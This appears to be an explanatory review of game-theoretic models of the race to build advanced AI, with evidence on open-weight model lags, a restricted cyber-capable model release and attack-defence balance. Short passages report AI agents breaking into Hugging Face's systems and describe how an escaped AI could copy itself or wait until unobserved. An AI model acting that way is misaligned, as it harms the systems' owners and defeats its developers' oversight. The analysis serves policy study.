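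Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20 percent, neither deploys anything while one of them is ahead. An improvement from 21 percent to 16 percent could increase the overall danger by making both states bolder. Further improvements would help, and small ones are more likely to help at high enmity, where states may already be willing to deploy the technology. One group therefore may not be able to protect everyone by publishing its safety methods, at least when the methods are only slightly better.

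Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such races. They paired players who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A player who won or tied risked a setback, and the risk rose with how often that player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

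People chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum of 90 percent as with one of 60 percent. Their choices depended more on what their opponents did. In the fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to choose more safely when both players had just played safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a disaster that hits everyone.

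### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

It seems natural that a bad enough disaster would make everybody slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not, because the disaster would hurt a developer just as much if its rival caused it. In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy artificial general intelligence takes most or all of its value, V. With probability p the system is safe, and otherwise both players lose D. Deploying costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

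- going first: p × V − (1 − p) × D − I
- going second: −(1 − p) × D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same on both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever p × V is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose p is 0.8, V is 20, I is 8 and D is 100. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and going second is worth −20. A player who has to choose between them will deploy, although both players would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the values of V for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 10 to 35. If D were 1,000, it would run from 10 to 260. A larger disaster doesn't change the incentive to deploy, but it widens the range of V in which players deploy and end up worse off than if nobody had.

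A larger disaster can also make a player more eager to deploy, if the player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its system is 80 percent likely to be safe and the rival's only 75 percent. With D at 100, going first avoids an expected loss of 5, and the player will deploy once V exceeds 3.75 instead of 10. Tan thinks this describes several AI companies whose leaders have said that they joined the race to keep the technology out of less responsible hands. Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, but at most one is right. If a developer thought its rival was more careful, a larger disaster would instead encourage it to hold back.

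Tan concludes that a limited accident, even one that convinces everybody of the danger, won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules. But the argument compares only going first with going second. If the rival would also hold back, then holding back means that nobody deploys. That outcome is worth 0 in the example, better than −12, and the size of the disaster matters again. Tan points out that nuclear deterrence works this way, since a country that doesn't attack can expect peace to continue. An accident could therefore slow the race if it convinced each side that the other had become frightened too.

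Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which two states either race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster, and if a pausing state wins, there is none. When the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three results:

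- If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if it expects the other to, which makes this an assurance game.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses whatever the other does.

In this model, the fear of disaster can stop a state from racing alone because a pausing state may still win. Against an equally capable rival that races, it has an 18 percent chance of winning, which lowers the risk of disaster from 15 percent to about 12. Pausing here means developing slowly and carefully. A state that stopped completely could not win, and against a rival that was certain to race, the harm from a disaster would again cancel out, as in Tan's model.

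When one state has a moderately large lead and a disaster would be twice as bad as winning is good, the leader in this model pauses even though the follower races. This raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Pausing is still sensible for the leader, since racing would add more risk than it was worth, but under the first-finisher rule it makes the careless side more likely to win.

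### Making second place worth having

In all these models, a smaller gap between winning and losing makes the race safer. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the winner must give the other team one sixth of the prize. The follower would then get about 0.67 whether it stayed behind or cut corners to win, so it has no reason to cut corners. This lets the leader be fully safe, and its payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83 after it pays the follower.

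In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study a version in which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes instead of to its rivals. If both teams valued the donation as highly as their own profits, the winner in this example would have to give away 60 percent to remove the risk. Bova and colleagues find that companies would gain most from promising to donate when the race is most dangerous. In Tan's example, with D at 100, the follower would need to receive about 42 percent of the value for neither player to deploy too early.

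Tan also considers making the winner pay a deposit, which it would lose if it released a system without an independent safety certificate. This works because the cost falls only on the player that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out. But to make the winner act as if it cared about both players' losses, the deposit would have to be twice what one player would lose in a global catastrophe, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that. A smaller deposit would still help somewhat.

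Sharing the prize has a weakness too. Bova and colleagues recognise that a powerful enough winner could break its promise to share. Money is also easier to share than military power. A government that races because it fears domination may not care much about a share of the profits.

### If nobody wins for good

The first-finisher rule applies only if the race has a definite end. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team builds its AI, and Stafford and colleagues end theirs when one side wins a decisive advantage or causes a disaster. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that winner-take-all assumptions may fail if several developers reach advanced AI at about the same time, or if theft and independent discovery prevent a monopoly. No release has ended the competition so far, and several companies keep overtaking each other.

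If several systems of similar power coexist, losing is less bad, so developers have less reason to hurry. In the example with a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 removed the risk from the winner's system. But the loser's system now gets built too, and the loser in that example had chosen a safety level of only 0.8 to keep up. If it releases its system at that level, everyone faces a 20 percent risk that the model leaves out. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their own model also omits what a loser might build later.

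The loser can no longer come first, so it could take the time to make its system safer, but it will probably do so only if there isn't another race to win. If developers are already competing over the next generation of AI, the loser has the same reason to hurry as before, and the risks add up from one generation to the next, even if a different company wins each time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents one of several recent models that have no finish line, in which the danger lasts as long as capabilities are ahead of safety.

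A race without an end does help cooperation in one way, because a developer can respond to a rival's carelessness or restraint in the next round. In a single race, a developer that has been cheated can do nothing about it afterwards. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to respond to their opponents, and were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had chosen it. Developers can do the same only if they can see what precautions their rivals are taking.

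## The case that every frontier developer adds to the risk

In several of the newest economic models of AI competition, developers share a hazard that accumulates month by month. A developer that holds back reduces that hazard somewhat, even when others are careless, but it can't protect everyone alone, as it could under the best-shot rule.

### How small risks add up

Economists describe such a danger with a hazard rate, the chance that a disaster happens in a given month if it hasn't happened yet. If the rate stays constant,

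chance of disaster = 1 − e^(−hazard rate × number of months)

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives 0.01 × 12 = 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 11 percent. To combine several developers whose systems can each cause a disaster, one adds their hazard rates before using the formula.

The 1 percent figure comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the group wants to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may run, for example at 1 percent a month. The table shows the total risk if every company reaches that cap.

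| Companies at 1 percent a month | Risk over one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 83% |
| 2 | 21% | 70% |
| 1 | 11% | 45% |

Over one year, each company that stops lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points, whatever the others do. Over five years, the first company to stop lowers the risk by much less than the last, because a disaster remains likely while the others continue. So when the total danger is high, a shared hazard becomes more like a weakest-link problem, in which caution has its full effect only when everyone is cautious.

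Slowing down doesn't automatically reduce the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk builds up in every month that a dangerous system is in use. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger system is dangerous in itself. A developer that takes twice as long over the same gains faces the same step risk and more months of state risk. The delay makes it safer only if people learn enough about controlling AI in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

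### Two firms and a moving safety limit

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether companies in this position could slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than full-speed AI development. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

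Here is an example with invented numbers. A firm's progress at full speed raises its own profit by 40 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are beyond the limit. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year, but they live with the hazard. If both keep level with safety knowledge, their profits grow by 10 percent a year without it. The formulas of Fudenberg and Koh then give three regions:

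- If the hazard is below 10 percent a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between 10 and 20 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not.

In the first region, both firms would rather race together than pace together, because they gain more from the extra growth than they expect to lose from the hazard. But a hazard of 5 percent a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of disaster over 20 years. A moderate danger may therefore be worse for the world than a severe one that makes both firms slow down. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms would race less readily if they cared about other people's losses.

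The middle region is an assurance game. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down against a rival determined to race gets only a short period of safety and gives up its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's cases, the leader loses about 1.5 percent of the value it would have had from racing at once, a small loss but enough to make it race.

Racing is no longer stable in the third region because the hazard is bad enough to make slowing down worthwhile for a leader at the limit of safety knowledge, even if its rival never slows. Slowing down gives the leader some risk-free time until the rival catches up.

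#### Why fear can be enough

Each firm keeps to a slower pace because it expects that if it speeds up, the other will too, leaving both in a race that is worse for them than restraint. The threat is believable because a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too. The firms can sustain this restraint without caring about the public or signing an agreement.

Tan's model, in which a shared disaster deters nobody, does not allow for such a response. Tan defends this by saying that cooperation can be stable while both sides are still deciding whether to race, but treats the rival's acceleration as the default once they are racing. So the two models disagree about whether a developer that slows down can still change what its rival does.

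Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety knowledge, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

Whether firms pause also depends on how far safety knowledge has fallen behind. A pause above the limit isn't safe, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up. If the hazard in the example is 15 percent a year and the firms discount future profits by 25 percent a year, two equally capable firms will pause if safety knowledge needs less than about 15 months to catch up, and race if it needs longer. Companies that delay an agreement too long could reach a point where none of them wants to pause.

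In this model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm's position. If one of two equal firms stops and the other continues, the hazard is the same as if both had continued. This is the weakest-link rule applied to restraint, since the least restrained firm determines how far capabilities run ahead of safety. A more cautious rival can reduce the hazard only by persuading that firm to slow down.

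### When rivals can't see each other's progress

In a second version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer deploys each new system after a fixed delay, and its rival can't see the system until then. Before the rival finds out, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps afterward. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, a year of secret racing gives a lead worth six months of full-speed work.

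Using the same profits and discount rate as before, the formulas give the longest delay at which firms would still pace:

| Hazard beyond the safety limit | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | about 8 months |
| 12% a year | about 17 months |
| 15% a year | about 4 years |
| 20% a year or more | any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when restraint is already a close call. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased systems could shorten the delay, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But they probably understate the problem, because in their analysis a hidden system poses no danger until its developer deploys it, whereas the AI system mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype.

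In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that cannot resume developing AI once they stop. Development creates the danger, which ends when both have stopped. Even if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition leads them to go further than a firm without an active rival would. In one example, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms continue until they have run a 78 percent risk of disaster, while a firm whose rival never started would stop at 44 percent.

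If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. The same happens however fast news travels if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a reckless firm that never stops. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster news can make things worse. A firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting, so each waits for the other to stop first. Even faster news solves this problem, because a firm that stops first can count on its rival to respond quickly.

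### Three labs in a race for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, models every lab as adding its own hazard, whether or not it is in front. This assumption suits dangers that any sufficiently advanced system could cause, while Fudenberg and Koh's rule suits dangers that appear only at the very frontier.

Three labs pass through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A disaster at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no disaster occurs, a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and a 12-month head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

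Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Gan identifies as the August 2026 post *How to pace the US frontier*. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Three labs would together produce that risk if each had an independent 37 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan then set the importance of a head start so that racing labs would choose to put half their computing power into capability research. The speed and danger of the race are therefore assumptions, and the results are how much changes when the labs stop racing.

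| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs decide separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row would maximise the labs' own joint value. It is less strict than the halt it resembles, because computing power in the model doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of a lab's supply is more than its entire supply at the start.

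#### Why each lab goes too fast

Under the common rule, the labs lose 0.25 percent of their future value by waiting a month, so they accept the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

A lab that decides alone bears the whole loss from its own delay, while two thirds of the protection goes to its rivals. For that reason alone, it waits only if the same delay by all three labs would lower the hazard by 0.75 points, three times what the common rule requires. It also loses 2.5 percent of its value because waiting worsens its chance at the prize. Tripling that loss adds 7.5 points, so the total requirement is about 8.3 points, or 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

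The share of the risk attributed to the prize for speed depends on whether it is removed before or after labs are made to count the harm to their rivals. Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, and making labs count that harm then lowers it to 6 percent. In that order, the prize accounts for 91 percent of the reduction. In the reverse order, the risk falls first to 33 percent and then to 6 percent, and the prize accounts for 39 percent of the reduction. Its average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm can be tempted by a prize one third as large.

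#### What survives other assumptions

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. But the prize then accounts for 44 percent of the reduction on average, and the rest comes from the harm that labs ignore. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and again leaves a risk of about 4 percent.

If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for the others' losses are enough to make the labs race this fast, even without a prize. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, although those figures don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is that low, sharing the prize might do little to slow the race.

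The result depends most on whether the extra time makes AI safer. In the main case, a year of safety research cuts every later hazard by almost two thirds. If the research didn't reduce hazards, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure, and even the common rule wouldn't slow the labs. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, so the 6 percent doesn't include disasters after it.

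### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan compares what happens when one lab commits to a lower research share and the other two respond in their own interest with what happens when a rule holds all three labs to the same share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's reduction that one lab achieves |
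|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit in the first row comes from the restrained lab's own system. If its rivals stayed at 50 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 61 percent. Their partial slowdown lowers it by another four points. If the labs adopted the 0.06 percent share one after another, while the rest stayed at full speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 61, then to 39, and finally to 6 percent. The last lab to join would reduce the risk the most, so an agreement that left out one of the three would lose much of its value.

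Going first would also reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize from one third to about 1 percent, according to the model's formulas. The lab therefore has strong reason to support a rule that binds everyone, but very little reason to go first.

Rivals don't always slow down in response, either. When the three labs are nearly alike, slight restraint by one slows the other two only if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times that amount. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about commitments. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, their result is that competitors should slow down if one company convincingly promises to be more careful.

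In Gan's model, a voluntary promise by all three labs to go slowly would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it could. The difference is largely one of timing. Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so nobody can punish a lab that breaks the promise, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at once. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, because they can respond to each other but see their rivals' research late and incompletely.

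If every lab had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, racing labs would speed up and still face a 54 percent risk. The risk would be 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

### More developers

In Gan's main case, labs put a larger share of their computing power into capability research when there are more of them. With two labs, each puts in 11 percent and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in 95 percent, the most it can, and the risk is 81 percent. Gan keeps the total hazard at any given research share the same however many labs there are, so the increase comes entirely from the labs' incentives. With more labs, each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the harm it causes.

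A real newcomer would also bring a dangerous system of its own. When Gan adds a fixed hazard for each lab, more competition can slow individual labs, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but total risk still rises with each lab added, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors study a race to be first to AGI, in which each firm decides once how to split its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they shift a larger share of it from safety to speed. This is closer to the effect of breaking up a large company than of a new one entering the market. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own computing power.

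Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, much like the players in Tan's suicide region. With fewer firms, they expect to gain from reaching AGI. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda as favouring both fewer competitors and more support for them.

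These models leave out the risk that merging labs could give a single company or government project a dangerous amount of power.

### If labs published everything

Gan's other way to end the race leaves speed unlimited but has every lab publish its capability findings immediately. All three labs would then always work from the same frontier, and a lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself. It could no longer gain a lead, or keep the benefit of speed while leaving its rivals most of the danger. It would therefore weigh that benefit against the danger as the common rule does, and the labs' average research share would fall to the same 0.06 percent.

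In practice, publication falls short of this. A lab that delays keeps its head start until it publishes, and Gan estimates that a three-month lead raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 25 percent. A lab can also keep its best findings private, which gives it a reason to speed up again. Checking how much computing power labs devote to safety would not have the same effect as publication, because it gives rivals no capability findings.

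Gan's labs are all in one country, and their number is fixed. In practice, published findings would also reach developers outside this group and help them build dangerous systems, and each of them would add to the hazard. A shared domestic rule has a related weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan's companion paper on two countries, finds that the rule lowering the domestic risk to 6 percent would let a foreign rival take the lead after about 14 months.

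## Whether a careful leader can protect everyone else: the evidence

Formal models have to make assumptions about how long a leader stays ahead and whether anyone can stop the harm a careless developer causes, but there is now evidence from 2025 and 2026 on both. Supporters of the best-shot and weakest-link views disagree about how long a lead lasts, whether safe AI can hold off unsafe AI, and whether less careful developers adopt the safety methods that careful ones invent.

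### How long a lead lasts

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models over open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and some developers publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Closed models, including the most capable American ones, stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers pay for access.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared publicly available models on December 3. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the overall score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the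 Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before.

Part of the difference comes from timing. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, after Barry's analysis. The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it grows daily until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. If a new open model arrived every four months and was two months behind on release, the measured gap would climb from two months to six, then drop back to two.

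The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests, but open models aren't always further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall ability and to one from February 2026 in cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short tasks and almost seven on long simulated attacks, in which a model has to work its way through a whole network. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

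Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six.

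#### What public models hide

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The actual lead depends on how long each side keeps a model to itself:

actual lead = public gap + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

Suppose the leader releases a model three months before the follower releases a comparable one. If the leader had already used its model internally for three months, and the follower released its own after two weeks, the leader is actually about five and a half months ahead. If the follower had also waited three months, the actual lead would be three months. A hidden lead gives a careful developer more time to prepare, but outsiders can't see whether it is using that time for safety.

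The gap also doesn't show how fast a follower could advance alone. Mowshowitz believes Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of Anthropic's Claude models, a practice called distillation. If that is right, some of the follower's speed came from the leader's products, and a leader that kept its best model private might stay ahead longer.

#### Falling costs and the number of capable actors

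Running a powerful model costs far less than training one, so an open-weight release lets many more people use such a model than could develop one. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

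The largest open models are harder to use. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which estimated an overall gap of 4.4 months. That estimate assumes people use the models through a hosting company. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight top-end chips, which few people own but many could rent. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects an underground market that sells criminals access to open models.

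The number of developers near the frontier is also growing. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems. A leader that wants to protect everyone has to stay ahead of all of them, and the first developer to publish its model's weights gives everyone else the capability.

On this evidence, a careful leader has three to seven months before people outside its control can use a similar model, and perhaps longer if it keeps its own model private. The best-shot rule can therefore hold only for protections that people can put in place within that time.

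### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use its lead in this way with Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in, with almost no human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the company would give the model to defenders instead of releasing it to the public. The 11 outside partners at the launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

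The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement.

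By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. In June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

#### What defenders fixed

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reported that by May 22 Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers and could confirm fixes for only 97, or 6 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

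That count came 45 days after the announcement and excludes the partners' repairs to their own products, so it probably understates what the project achieved. But at that pace, maintainers would have fixed only about 300 of those 1,596 flaws by late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding the details behind its figures and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how many of the unfixed flaws attackers could have used. The published totals count flaws, but nobody knows how many attacks the project prevented.

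#### How soon others caught up

OpenAI released a similarly capable model, GPT-5.5, in the same month. AISI tested whether each model could complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by June, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI had adapted for security work was beating Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on key tests.

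Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. In one of their tests, each model had to exploit flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 was further behind the frontier in Barry's wider set of cyber tests.

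OpenAI caught up within weeks, but that did not end the defenders' head start. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. The head start lasted until one capable developer gave the ability to everyone:

head start = date of the first unrestricted release − date defenders got access

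Anthropic alone could decide when defenders got access, so the search for flaws followed the best-shot rule. The time available for that search followed the weakest-link rule, because any capable developer could end the defenders' head start.

#### When a fix helps the attacker

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it to attackers. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before they reach users' computers, and an attacker can study a fix to work out which flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to produce working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Once a user visited a malicious page, the attacker could read files on their computer.

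An attacker who studies a published fix to find the flaw needs less skill than the defender who first found it. A leader that finds thousands of flaws will therefore produce thousands of fixes for weaker models to study, unless software companies deliver fixes to users almost as soon as they publish them.

Saxe instead objects that restricting Mythos kept the best tool from many honest defenders while open models were already giving attackers something nearly as good. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, likewise argued in June that nobody could still keep powerful hacking AI out of malicious hands. These arguments are much stronger for June or August than for April, when attackers had no comparable open model. A restricted release makes most sense early and should widen as the follower gets closer. Anthropic did widen access, though presumably more slowly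 than Saxe wanted.

### Why attack and defence differ between dangers

The balance of attack and defence compares how difficult it is to do some harm with how difficult it is to prevent it. A careful leader can protect many people if preventive measures are easy to take and to spread. But if one easy attack can defeat years of preparation, the leader's care does little to protect them once somebody careless has the same capability.

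#### Cyberattacks

Several features of software favour a defender with a lead. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and a defender can find them before an attacker does. One fix can protect millions of computers. An organisation with good backups can recover from many attacks, though not from the theft of secrets.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws that an attacker's AI could find, and each search turns up one of them at random. If the leader's AI has found 95 and users have installed the fixes, the attacker will need 20 times as many searches on average to find a flaw that still works. That makes an attack much harder but still possible, since the attacker needs only one flaw. Users who haven't installed the fixes get no protection from the leader's work.

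Defenders may therefore do badly at first, while they fix decades of old flaws, and better later. AISI's simulated networks lack people and tools actively defending them, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But hospitals and small firms often have weaker protection.

#### Biological weapons

Protecting people from an engineered virus would take longer than patching software. Defenders would have to detect the virus, design a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. People would die while the doses were being made. A lead of three to seven months is short for all of this.

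Attackers have to obtain materials, do laboratory work and release the virus before they are caught or infect themselves. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious orders, and governments can monitor sewage for new diseases. A careful leader could use its AI to help with both. These defences make an attack less likely to succeed, but they have to work in every country where an attacker might try.

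AI models can weaken one of the obstacles by supplying expertise. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. These results don't show that GLM-5.2 could guide a beginner through making a weapon. If a later open model could, a refusal by Claude or GPT would not protect anyone from a person who had downloaded that model.

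#### AI acting on its own

An AI system escaping its developer's control might start with the same methods as a human hacker, so better software security would make escape harder. Defenders might also notice it early, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. But unlike a flaw in a program, an escaped system could adapt to the defence by copying itself to other computers or waiting until nobody was looking for it.

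Mythos gave defenders a head start over attackers who had weaker models. A careless follower's system would also be weaker than the leader's, so the leader might have months to prepare for it. But a dangerous system could come from the leader, much as the Hugging Face attack came from one of the leading companies. In that case, nobody would have had a more capable AI to find the weaknesses it might use.

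A lead therefore protects people from systems that are less capable than the leader's. It offers much less protection from the leader's own mistakes.

### Whether careless developers adopt safety methods

Less defence would be needed if every developer used the best methods available. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, seven outside reviewers assessed how far nine companies do this. No company earned an overall grade above C+. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

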